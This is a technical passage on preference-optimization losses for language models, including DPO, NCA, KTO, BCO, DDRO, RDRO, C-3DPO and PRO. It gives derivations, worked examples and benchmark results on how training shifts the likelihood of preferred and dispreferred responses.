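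The clearest damage occurred in safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals. The researchers used a separate model to classify the responses and labeled refusals as preferred. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. Over 70 percent of the prompts produced two refusals, so most of the training pairs ranked one refusal above another.

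The loss fell as intended, but the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. The drop on held-out prompts was similar. The training did not target helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop. Much as with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of refusals in general, and that probability moved to compliant responses.

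Two checks support this reading. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals had higher length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with one of each, and training on either of the first two kinds alone also reduced refusals. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals.

Damage can also extend to abilities unrelated to the preference data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B after ordinary DPO scored roughly what guessing would achieve on two multiple-choice tests: 22.7 percent on ARC, a science test that usually offers four options, and 11.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten. With rescaled gradients, it scored 60.9 and 30.3 percent. On Qwen2.5-7B, which ordinary DPO had not broken, rescaling raised the average over six tests only from 44.8 to 45.3. The large gain on Mistral therefore came from rescuing a failed run, and it would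 be wrong to expect the same gain wherever preferred responses lose probability.

Evidence about difficult pairs is less direct. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' quality ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the difference shrank, which they suggest is due to displacement. But responses with similar ratings can have very different representations, and the pairs with small differences also produced slower learning and less accurate implicit rewards, so unclear labels could explain the result equally well.

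Samples from the trained policy show where the probability went, whereas log-densities cover only the responses that someone thought to score, so they cannot establish whether a particular fall is harmful. The useful comparison samples responses to the same prompts before and after training and measures the property that the annotators were judging, such as the share of refusals or correct answers. Detecting rare failures takes many samples. A kind of response with a probability of 1 percent has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 300 samples, but only a 26 percent chance in 30.

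## Losses that score each response separately

Unlike DPO, several later losses have a separate term for each response, so the two implicit rewards in a pair can no longer rise or fall by the same amount without changing the loss. Each term needs a neutral point, the implicit reward above which a response counts as good. The methods differ mainly in how they set this point.

### From binary NCE to NCA

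Chen and colleagues, whose InfoNCA paper derives DPO from ranking NCE, also built a loss on binary NCE and called it noise contrastive alignment (NCA). Its classifier takes one response and predicts whether it came from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ or from the reference model. They write $\alpha$ for the strength of the KL penalty, so that $\beta$ sets only the scale of the implicit reward. If the two sources supply equal numbers of responses, the best classifier is

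$$P(y\text{ is from }\pi^*\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}-\log Z(x)\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the reward normalizer, now with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. It does not cancel here, because there is only one response. The model's classifier is $\sigma(\hat r)$, so the two agree when

$$\hat r(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}-\log Z(x).$$

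Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly. But weighting the reference model's samples by $\exp(r/\alpha)/Z(x)$ gives the same averages, which leads to the NCA loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NCA}}=-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)}{Z(x)}\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y))+\log\sigma(-\hat r(x,y))\right].$$

The first term raises the implicit reward of good responses, and the second lowers it for every response. Chen and colleagues estimate $Z(x)$ for each prompt from the ratings of its $K$ responses.

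They point out that the best response has an implicit reward of at least zero at this optimum, because the highest reward can't be below the average that $\log Z(x)$ represents. They list this as an advantage over InfoNCA and DPO. But the exact DPO solution has the same property when the comparisons cover all responses, since its implicit reward is also the true reward minus a log-average. The guarantee also doesn't cover every response that wins a comparison, as response C showed in the three-response example.

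### The mismatch with a softmax policy

Binary NCE learns a normalized distribution only if the model can represent one at the right level. Here the modeled distribution is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r)$, so Chen and colleagues state the requirement

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(\hat r(x,y))\big]=1.$$

In their implementation, however, $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of two language models, and for such a reward the softmax layers guarantee a different equation, $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(\hat r/\beta)]=1$. The two are the same equation when $\beta=1$. For $\beta$ below one, Jensen's inequality gives

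$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(\hat r)\big]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right]\le1,$$

with equality only if the policy equals the reference model. So unless $\beta=1$, a policy that has learned anything cannot satisfy NCA's requirement, and the binary loss is misspecified.

The three-response example shows the size of the problem. Let the rewards be 0, 1.386 and 0.693 as before, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

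| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1 |
| Optimal policy for $\alpha=1$ | 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.273 | 1 |
| Implicit reward at the NCA optimum | −0.788 | 0.598 | −0.095 | |
| "Probabilities" needed to produce it | 0.00015 | 118.4 | 0.116 | 118.6 |
| Softmax policy with the lowest NCA loss | 0.00015 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 1 |
| Its implicit reward | −0.789 | 0.113 | −0.147 | |

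To match the classifier exactly, B would need a probability of 118. A real policy does best by giving B most of the probability, which still leaves its implicit reward far too low. The implicit rewards of B and C then differ by 0.26, while their true rewards differ by 0.69. As in Ma and Collins's two-parameter example, forcing the wrong level on a binary loss also distorts the differences.

Setting $\beta=1$ and controlling the KL penalty through $\alpha$ would avoid the mismatch. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ by default in their chat experiments and 0.1 in their reasoning experiments.

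### The target for a preferred response

For preference pairs without ratings, Chen and colleagues let $\alpha$ approach zero, so that the preferred response receives all the weight in the first term. The loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l),$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Differentiating with respect to each gives

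$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat r_w}=\tfrac32\,\sigma(\hat r_w)-1,\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat r_l}=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\hat r_l).$$

The derivative with respect to $\hat r_l$ is always positive, so training lowers $\hat r_l$ without limit. The derivative with respect to $\hat r_w$ is zero when $\sigma(\hat r_w)=2/3$, or $\hat r_w=\ln 2\approx0.693$. Above that value, training lowers the preferred response's reward.

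The 2 in $\ln 2$ is the number of responses. With $K$ rated responses, the same calculation gives response $i$ a target of $\ln(Kw_i)$, where $w_i$ is its softmax weight, so no target can exceed $\ln K$. Comparing four responses instead of two therefore doubles the highest possible target, from $\ln 2$ to $\ln 4$, regardless of how people rate the responses.

Dividing the target by $\beta$ gives the change in log-density.

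| $\beta$ | Log-ratio at $\hat r=\ln2$ | Increase in probability | Maximum share of reference samples that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2 times | 1 in 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1,024 times | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 69 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ times | 1 in $1.3\times10^{30}$ |

The last column follows from Markov's inequality. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages one over the reference model's samples, so at most one sample in 1,024 can have a ratio of 1,024 or more. If the reference model generated both responses in every pair, half of its samples are preferred responses, so most preferred responses cannot reach the target at $\beta=0.1$. A large model could still reach it on the training responses by memorizing them, since each starts with a tiny probability.

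At the start of training, NCA pushes in the same direction as DPO. Both implicit rewards are zero, so the loss's derivatives with respect to them are −1/4 and 1/4, half the size of DPO's. By the condition of Chen, Wu and colleagues for overlapping gradients, a preferred response that would fall in DPO's first step would also fall in NCA's. Later in training, NCA's push on the dispreferred response weakens as that response becomes less likely, whereas DPO always pushes the two responses with equal strength. In the earlier example, where the gradients had lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the upward push had to be 1.2 times the downward one for the preferred response to stop falling. NCA reaches this ratio when $\hat r_l$ is about −0.3. With those gradients held fixed and $\beta=0.1$, the preferred log-density would dip by about 0.1 and then recover.

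### Preferred against dispreferred

NCA's noise samples include both responses in a pair. A simpler method uses the labels directly, training a classifier to separate preferred responses from dispreferred ones with the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$. The best classifier has log-odds of $\log(p_w/p_l)$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses. This loss is not invariant to adding the same constant to both rewards.

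To see what level it learns, suppose the reference model generates both responses in each pair. A response $y$ then wins a share of its comparisons equal to

$$\omega(y)=\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big],$$

and $p_w/p_l=\omega/(1-\omega)$. The classifier's output is the chance of beating an average opponent.

| Response | True reward | Win rate against reference samples | Log-odds |
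|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.360 | −0.575 |
| B | 1.386 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| C | 0.693 | 0.517 | 0.067 |

Averaging over opponents of different strength pulls win rates toward one half, which slightly compresses the differences. B is ahead of A by 1.284 instead of 1.386. The level depends entirely on the opponents. C's log-odds would be 0.69 if annotators compared it only with A, and −0.69 if they compared it only with B. A prompt-only shift in the true rewards doesn't change any win rate, so this loss does not recover the reward level either.

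A softmax policy cannot represent these log-odds either, because the probabilities needed to produce them would sum to 1.15 at $\beta=1$ and to about 358 at $\beta=0.1$. Giving each input its own constant solved this kind of problem in the earlier discussion of conditional models. For $\beta=0.1$, subtracting $\delta=-0.59$ from all three implicit rewards before classifying them would make an exact fit possible.

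Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, arrived at such a shift by another route. They wanted to explain why alignment works with "thumbs-up" and "thumbs-down" labels on single responses, and proved that the classification loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. The proof is short. Expanding the product of the two sigmoids gives

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)=\log\big(1+e^{-\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}+e^{-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)}\big),$$

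which is the DPO loss with two extra positive terms inside the logarithm. Subtracting the same $\delta$ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss alone but changes the extra terms, and their sum is smallest at the midpoint, $\delta=(\hat r_w+\hat r_l)/2$. In practice Jung and colleagues average the midpoint over the dataset and update it as a moving average, so all prompts share one $\delta$.

If every pair had its own midpoint, the loss would depend only on the margin, as in DPO. With one shared $\delta$, shifting the implicit rewards of all responses to a single prompt changes the loss, but shifting those of all training responses equally does not. For example, if every implicit reward falls by 2, the average $\delta$ also falls by 2 and the loss stays the same. The loss therefore leaves the overall level of the implicit rewards undetermined, even though it scores each response separately.

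The method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), also corrects for differences between the prompts that led to approved and disapproved responses. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, for example, its approved responses are mostly about writing and its disapproved ones about code. BCO trains a small classifier on the prompts and uses it to reweight the disapproved responses. In a test with the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2, the win rate against GPT-3.5 was 12.2 percent with plain cross-entropy, 13.8 with the shift, 14.8 with the reweighting and 16.2 with both.

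### Neutral points in KTO, APO-zero and Cal-DPO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its neutral point from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to what they expect. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use responses labeled desirable or undesirable. With equal weights on the two labels, the losses are

$$1-\sigma(\hat r-\beta z_0)\ \text{ for a desirable response},\qquad1-\sigma(\beta z_0-\hat r)\ \text{ for an undesirable one},$$

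where $z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Since $\beta z_0$ is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, a response counts as a gain only if its implicit reward is above what the policy currently produces.

Sampling from the policy at each step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid the matched pairs because those responses are unusually good or bad by design. The estimate is biased, it is the same for every example in the batch, and no gradient passes through it.

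Anchored preference optimization, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, has a variant called APO-zero, which keeps the neutral point at the reference model. As Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, write it, the loss for a pair is

$$1-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l).$$

This is the KTO loss for one desirable and one undesirable response with $z_0=0$. If the policy in the three-response example were $\pi^*$ and $\beta=1$, the neutral point would be 0.157 for KTO, 0 for APO-zero, and −0.165 for BCO (the average implicit reward of the reference model's samples).

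Cal-DPO, a 2024 method by Xiao and colleagues, keeps a pairwise term and adds squared penalties that pull the implicit reward of the preferred response toward 1/2 and that of the dispreferred one toward −1/2. The designers, not annotators, chose these targets. At $\beta=0.1$ they correspond to log-ratios of 5 and −5, which make the preferred response 148 times as likely as under the reference model and the dispreferred one 1/148 as likely. A policy cannot reach both targets on all the reference model's responses, because if half of them by probability became 148 times as likely, their total probability would be about 74.

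KTO and APO-zero fix a neutral point but do not recover a reward. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels for a response are favorable. With the neutral point held fixed, the average loss is a constant minus $(2p-1)\sigma(\hat r-\beta z_0)$. Minimizing it pushes the implicit reward up without limit when $p$ is above one half, whether $p$ is 0.52 or 0.99, and down without limit when $p$ is below one half. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, so it would stop at the log-odds of $p$. However, the sigmoid loss has a very small gradient for examples that the policy already contradicts strongly, which Ethayarajh and colleagues consider useful when labels are noisy.

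The next table applies these losses to the two outcomes from the earlier example, which have equal DPO loss. The implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses are 1.0 and −1.8 in the first outcome and −1.0 and −3.8 in the second. For the second outcome, the last column gives the ratio of the loss's upward push on the preferred response to its downward push on the dispreferred one.

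| Loss | Preferred rises | Both fall | Ratio of pushes when both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, no shift | 0.47 | 1.34 | 33 |
| Cross-entropy, shifted to the pair's midpoint | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 |
| APO-zero | 0.41 | 0.75 | 9 |
| NCA | 1.05 | 1.48 | 55 |

All the losses except DPO and the one that uses a separate midpoint for each pair favor the first outcome and push the preferred response back up in the second. They don't guarantee these results, because the responses share weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that under KTO, the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses both decline when the learning rate is too high.

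Ablations of KTO suggest that the neutral point was not the main reason for its results. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on GSM8K mathematics problems and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with $z_0=0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
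| KTO with a log-sigmoid in place of the sigmoid | 42.5 | 43.2 |

Removing the reference point lowered the score on each test by about 4 points. Changing the shape of the loss lowered the scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points and removed nearly all the advantage over DPO.

### Estimating the distribution of preferred responses

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to change the formula that connects the classifier to the policy. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, assume that the reference model wrote the responses and that annotators approved a fixed share $t$ of them for every prompt. The reference model is then a mixture:

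$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p_w+(1-t)\,p_l.$$

If the policy $\pi_\theta$ models $p_w$, the distribution of dispreferred responses must be the remainder of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is $(\pi_{\text{ref}}-t\pi_\theta)/(1-t)$. Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) trains the log-ratio of these two distributions to separate preferred from dispreferred responses. Because both distributions sum to one, the log-ratio automatically has the right level. In the three-response example with $t=1/2$, the policy (0.288, 0.402, 0.310) gives exactly the log-odds −0.575, 0.708 and 0.067.

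Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO converges to $p_w$ whatever rule people's preferences follow. But $p_w$ is not the optimal policy $\pi^*$. In the example, $p_w$ has an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the reference model and 0.95 for the optimal policy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses also converges to $p_w$, so the dispreferred responses add nothing with unlimited data, though they may reduce the error on a finite dataset.

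The formula also fails if $\pi_\theta$ rises above $\pi_{\text{ref}}/t$ for some response, because the remainder becomes negative and the log-ratio is undefined. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient and applied a log-sigmoid to each example's loss to suppress them. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out that the consistency proof does not cover the modified loss.

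Their replacement, RDRO, keeps the mixture assumption but compares preferred responses with the whole mixture. The ratio $p_w/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can never exceed $1/t$, and the policy represents it directly as $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $u=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the loss is

$$(1+t)\log(1+e^{u_w})-u_w+(1-t)\log(1+e^{u_l}).$$

Writing out the sigmoids shows that at $t=1/2$ this is exactly the pairwise NCA loss with $\beta=1$, although Takahashi and colleagues do not mention the equivalence. The upward push on a preferred response stops when its probability has doubled, which is the same $\ln2$ target as before. So pairwise NCA at $\beta=1$ is correctly specified, but for pairs from the reference model it learns the distribution of preferred responses, not $\pi^*$. Going further than doubling requires lowering $\beta$, which brings back the mismatch.

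Takahashi and colleagues trained four models on 6,750 preference pairs. For every method except DPO, they split the pairs into single responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Model | KTO | DDRO | RDRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

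The researchers set $t$ to 0.5 here, so the RDRO column also shows how pairwise NCA performs at $\beta=1$. DPO was clearly better than RDRO on the two Qwen models and worse on the two Llama models, so neither relative nor separate scoring was consistently better. On a second dataset, where each prompt had only one labeled response and DPO could not be used, RDRO reached 17.3 percent on the largest model, compared with 15.7 for DDRO and 9.3 for KTO. The KTO figures may be too low, because all methods used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. The datasets do not satisfy the mixture assumption, because other models wrote the responses and the share of good ones varies by prompt. RDRO's scores changed little when the researchers varied $t$, which suggests that the method works for reasons beyond the consistency theorem.

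In Higuchi and Suzuki's own tests on older models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, DDRO had performed about as well as DPO or slightly better on five benchmarks.

### Results in reasoning, chat and speech

The best-known evidence for separate scoring comes from Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiments on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for mathematics, code and logic. They trained two Mistral models with DPO and NCA, using a $\beta$ of 0.1 for both methods, and averaged the scores on eight tests.

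| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

DPO made the preferred responses less likely, while NCA made them more likely. Chen and colleagues think this matters for reasoning because the preferred response is often a correct solution, while in chat it is only the better of two answers. The results for the larger model support a narrower claim, since NCA improved it by 1.6 points and most of the gap between the methods comes from DPO lowering its scores, such as from 61.0 to 47.6 on the programming test HumanEval. For the smaller model, most of NCA's gain comes from two sets of simple word problems, where scores rose from 26.9 to 65.3 and from 35.8 to 74.3.

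NCA had little advantage in general chat. After training on UltraFeedback with two responses per prompt, InfoNCA, which is practically the same as DPO in this setting, scored 7.38 out of 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench and won 90.7 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval. NCA scored 7.32 and won 89.9 percent. But Chen and colleagues found NCA less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, while DPO sometimes collapsed.

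In October 2026, Vu and colleagues found a similar difference in sensitivity in models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. They used human recordings as preferred responses and the model's own output as dispreferred ones. The table shows results for the model CosyVoice. The word error rate is the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong. The last two columns give the change in log-density per token on fixed test sequences.

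| Loss | $\beta$ | Word error rate (%) | Human recordings | Model's original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 3.87 | | |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59 | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78 | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73 | +0.083 | −0.516 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77 | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76 | +0.033 | −0.420 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67 | +0.061 | −7.078 |

DPO made the preferred recordings less likely and the speech harder to understand, severely so at the lower $\beta$. A weighted version of DPO did the same. The two losses that score each response separately made the preferred recordings more likely at both values of $\beta$ and slightly improved the speech.

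The NCA rows also allow a rough check of the $\ln2$ target. If training had reached it, the log-ratio of the recordings would be ten times as large at $\beta=0.01$ as at $\beta=0.1$, but it was less than twice as large. Two epochs of training evidently stopped far short of the optimum at $\beta=0.01$, which would make each recording about $10^{30}$ times as likely.

In other runs from the same study, raising the likelihood of preferred responses did not reliably improve quality. When a stronger speech model, Qwen3-TTS, supplied the preferred responses, DPO again made them less likely, by 0.318 per token, yet CosyVoice's error rate fell from 3.87 to 3.27 percent. NCA made them more likely, but the error rate fell only to 3.62 percent. With a different model, GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero raised the log-density of human recordings by 0.138 per token, while the error rate on one test set rose from 9.50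 to 11.78 percent.

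## Adding a term that limits how probability moves

Another group of methods adds a term to DPO's pairwise loss. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so both responses can lose probability without the loss increasing. The extra term puts a second constraint on the pair. The annotators' preferences don't determine this constraint, so each method has to assume one.

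### A constraint on the pair

C-3DPO, the method of Asadi and colleagues, requires

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x))+\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))=\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x))+\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)),$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function. The right-hand side stays fixed during training, so the two probabilities cannot both rise or both fall.

If the target probability of winning is above one half, then at the minimum of the pairwise loss, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is larger for the preferred response than for the dispreferred one. If the dispreferred response's probability had not fallen, its ratio would be at least one and the preferred response's ratio would be above one, so the left-hand side would exceed the right. The dispreferred response's probability must therefore fall, and the preferred response's probability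 must rise to compensate.

Asadi and colleagues tried two choices of $\varphi$. With $\varphi(p)=p$, the total probability of the pair stays the same. With $\varphi(p)=\log p$, the product stays the same, so $\hat r_w+\hat r_l=0$. In their earlier example, the reference probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01 and the loss required a ratio of 20. Fixing the total gives probabilities of 0.029 and 0.0014, while fixing the product gives 0.063 and 0.0032.

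The two versions differ much more for long responses. For example, if the reference log-densities are −50 for the preferred response and −52 for the dispreferred one, with $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 2.8, fixing the product moves each log-density by 14, to −36 and −66. Fixing the total lets the preferred response gain at most the probability that the dispreferred one started with, so its log-density cannot rise above −49.87, and almost all the change has to come from lowering the dispreferred response's log-density.

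In practice, C-3DPO uses a penalty instead of a strict constraint. The logarithmic version of the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}\big(\hat r_w+\hat r_l\big)^2.$$

Asadi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0002. The two outcomes compared earlier both have a DPO loss of 0.06. With this $\lambda$, the penalty is 0.01 when the preferred response becomes more likely (log-ratios of 10 and −18) and 0.46 when both responses become less likely (−10 and −38), so the total loss is clearly lower in the first case. But the proof no longer applies, because other terms can outweigh a penalty.

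The constraint suits datasets with one comparison per prompt. If annotators compared every pair among responses A, B and C, the logarithmic constraints would require $\hat r_A+\hat r_B$, $\hat r_B+\hat r_C$ and $\hat r_A+\hat r_C$ to be zero. Every implicit reward would then be zero, so the policy would have to match the reference model. Without the constraints, the same comparisons would determine the optimal policy.

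Even with separate pairs, the logarithmic constraint cannot hold everywhere. When the reference model writes both responses, their average implicit reward on held-out pairs is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. A model can meet the constraint on its training pairs only because those pairs contain a tiny fraction of the responses it could write.

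Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the answers with those of a DPO model. The logarithmic version did better than the version that fixes the pair's total probability. It also scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO, Cal-DPO and DPO-Positive (described below), and it beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. When they trained GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts, C-3DPO improved on DPO at higher sampling temperatures. The logarithmic version can let the pair's total probability grow a millionfold, so conserving that total is evidently not what helps most.

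### A penalty on the pair's total

Im and colleagues arrived at nearly the same term by a different argument. They start from the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

which is algebraically identical to the squared penalty in the version of C-3DPO that fixes the total. Their reasoning is that the DPO loss leaves out the partition function, so training has no incentive to preserve it. But the softmax already holds the policy normalizer at one, and what drifts is the share of probability that belongs to the two responses in the pair.

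Im and colleagues then replace each probability with a length-normalized one, $\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This makes the penalty less sensitive to length, but the normalized values of different responses can sum to more than 1. For example, two 100-token responses with log-probabilities of −50 and −52 have normalized values of 0.607 and 0.595, which sum to 1.20. The penalty used in training therefore keeps the typical token probability in the pair near its starting value, but it does not conserve probability.

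N-DPO adds this penalty to a length-normalized DPO loss. N-SimPO adds it to SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. In the table, "chat" is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "tests" is the average change in accuracy, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Method | Mistral-7B chat | Llama-3.1-8B chat | OLMo-7B chat | Mistral tests | Llama tests | OLMo tests |
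|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 | | | |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3 | 26.7 | 5.2 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1 | 25.5 | 8.7 | −3.4 | +3.7 | −4.8 |

The paper's abstract reports relative gains on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of over 20 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9 percent on general benchmarks. The table supports the figure for general benchmarks, where average accuracy is 71.2 percent with N-DPO and 65.0 percent with DPO. But the AlpacaEval 2 score rises from 21.7 to 25.0, which is a gain of only 15 percent. Adding the penalty to SimPO had mixed results. It helped Llama on the tests and OLMo in chat, but lowered OLMo's test accuracy by a further 4 points.

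Much of N-DPO's advantage may come from length normalization and other changes in training. In a separate comparison, Im and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the normalization. Restoring the penalty raised the chat score from 28.5 to 29.4 for Llama, from 20.2 to 22.1 for Mistral and from 7.3 to 8.0 for OLMo. The paper does not explain why these N-DPO scores differ from the ones in its main table. The selected N-DPO runs also used about three times the learning rate of the DPO runs.

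The chosen settings would suggest a small effect. For Llama, $\beta$ was 3 and $\lambda$ was 0.025. If the two 100-token responses fell to −60 and −90, the penalty would push the preferred response up with less than 1 percent of the force of the DPO term. N-DPO did keep the likelihood of preferred responses roughly steady on Llama. But in token counts for the other two models, the average log-probability change per token was more negative with N-DPO than with DPO (−0.48 against −0.30 for Mistral, and −0.38 against −0.16 for OLMo).

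### A comparison with everything unseen

The second equation can also come from the responses outside the pair. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, begin by rewriting the DPO loss. Let $d$ be the difference between two implicit rewards and $p$ the probability that people prefer the first response. Since $\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)=d$, the expected loss for the pair is

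$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)=-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)d+\mathrm{KL}\left(\tfrac12\,\Big\|\,\sigma(d)\right)+\log 2,$$

where the KL divergence compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability $\sigma(d)$. The first term is the optimizer. Averaged over all pairs, it becomes a sum over single responses, each weighted by how far its win rate is above or below one half. The second term is the regularizer, which pulls $d$ toward zero and does not depend on anyone's preferences.

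Because the regularizer needs no labels, we could in principle compute it for all possible pairs. It would then be zero only if every implicit reward were equal, which for a normalized policy means that the policy equals the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes the regularizer only for labeled pairs. A shift that moves both members of a pair equally changes neither the regularizer, because $d$ stays the same, nor the optimizer, because its weights sum to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that likelihoods are undetermined because the regularizer is restricted to labeled pairs.

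They prove that with the full regularizer, any optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every unlabeled response by the same constant $C$. The multiplier is above $C$ for responses with above-average scores and below $C$ for those with below-average scores. If a prompt has one preferred and one dispreferred response, the preferred one must gain probability. When $C$ is at least one, this follows because the preferred response's multiplier is above $C$. When $C$ is below one, every other response loses probability, so the preferred one must gain it for the total to remain one.

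No one can sum over all responses, so their method, PRO, treats everything unlabeled as a single "hyper response" $H$. Its probability is whatever the labeled responses leave over, and its implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,H)=\beta\log\frac{1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Guo and colleagues prove that this grouping does not change the optimal probabilities of the labeled responses. For each real comparison, PRO then adds two artificial ties, one between $H$ and the preferred response and the other between $H$ and the dispreferred response.

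For long responses, however, $\hat r(x,H)$ is practically zero. If two responses with log-densities of −50 and −52 both became a million times more likely, $\hat r(x,H)$ would still be only about $-2\times10^{-17}$ at $\beta=0.1$. Guo and colleagues found that its value and gradient were negligible, and they set it to zero in all their experiments. The loss for a pair is then, up to a constant,

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)+\log\cosh\frac{\hat r_w}{2}+\log\cosh\frac{\hat r_l}{2}.$$

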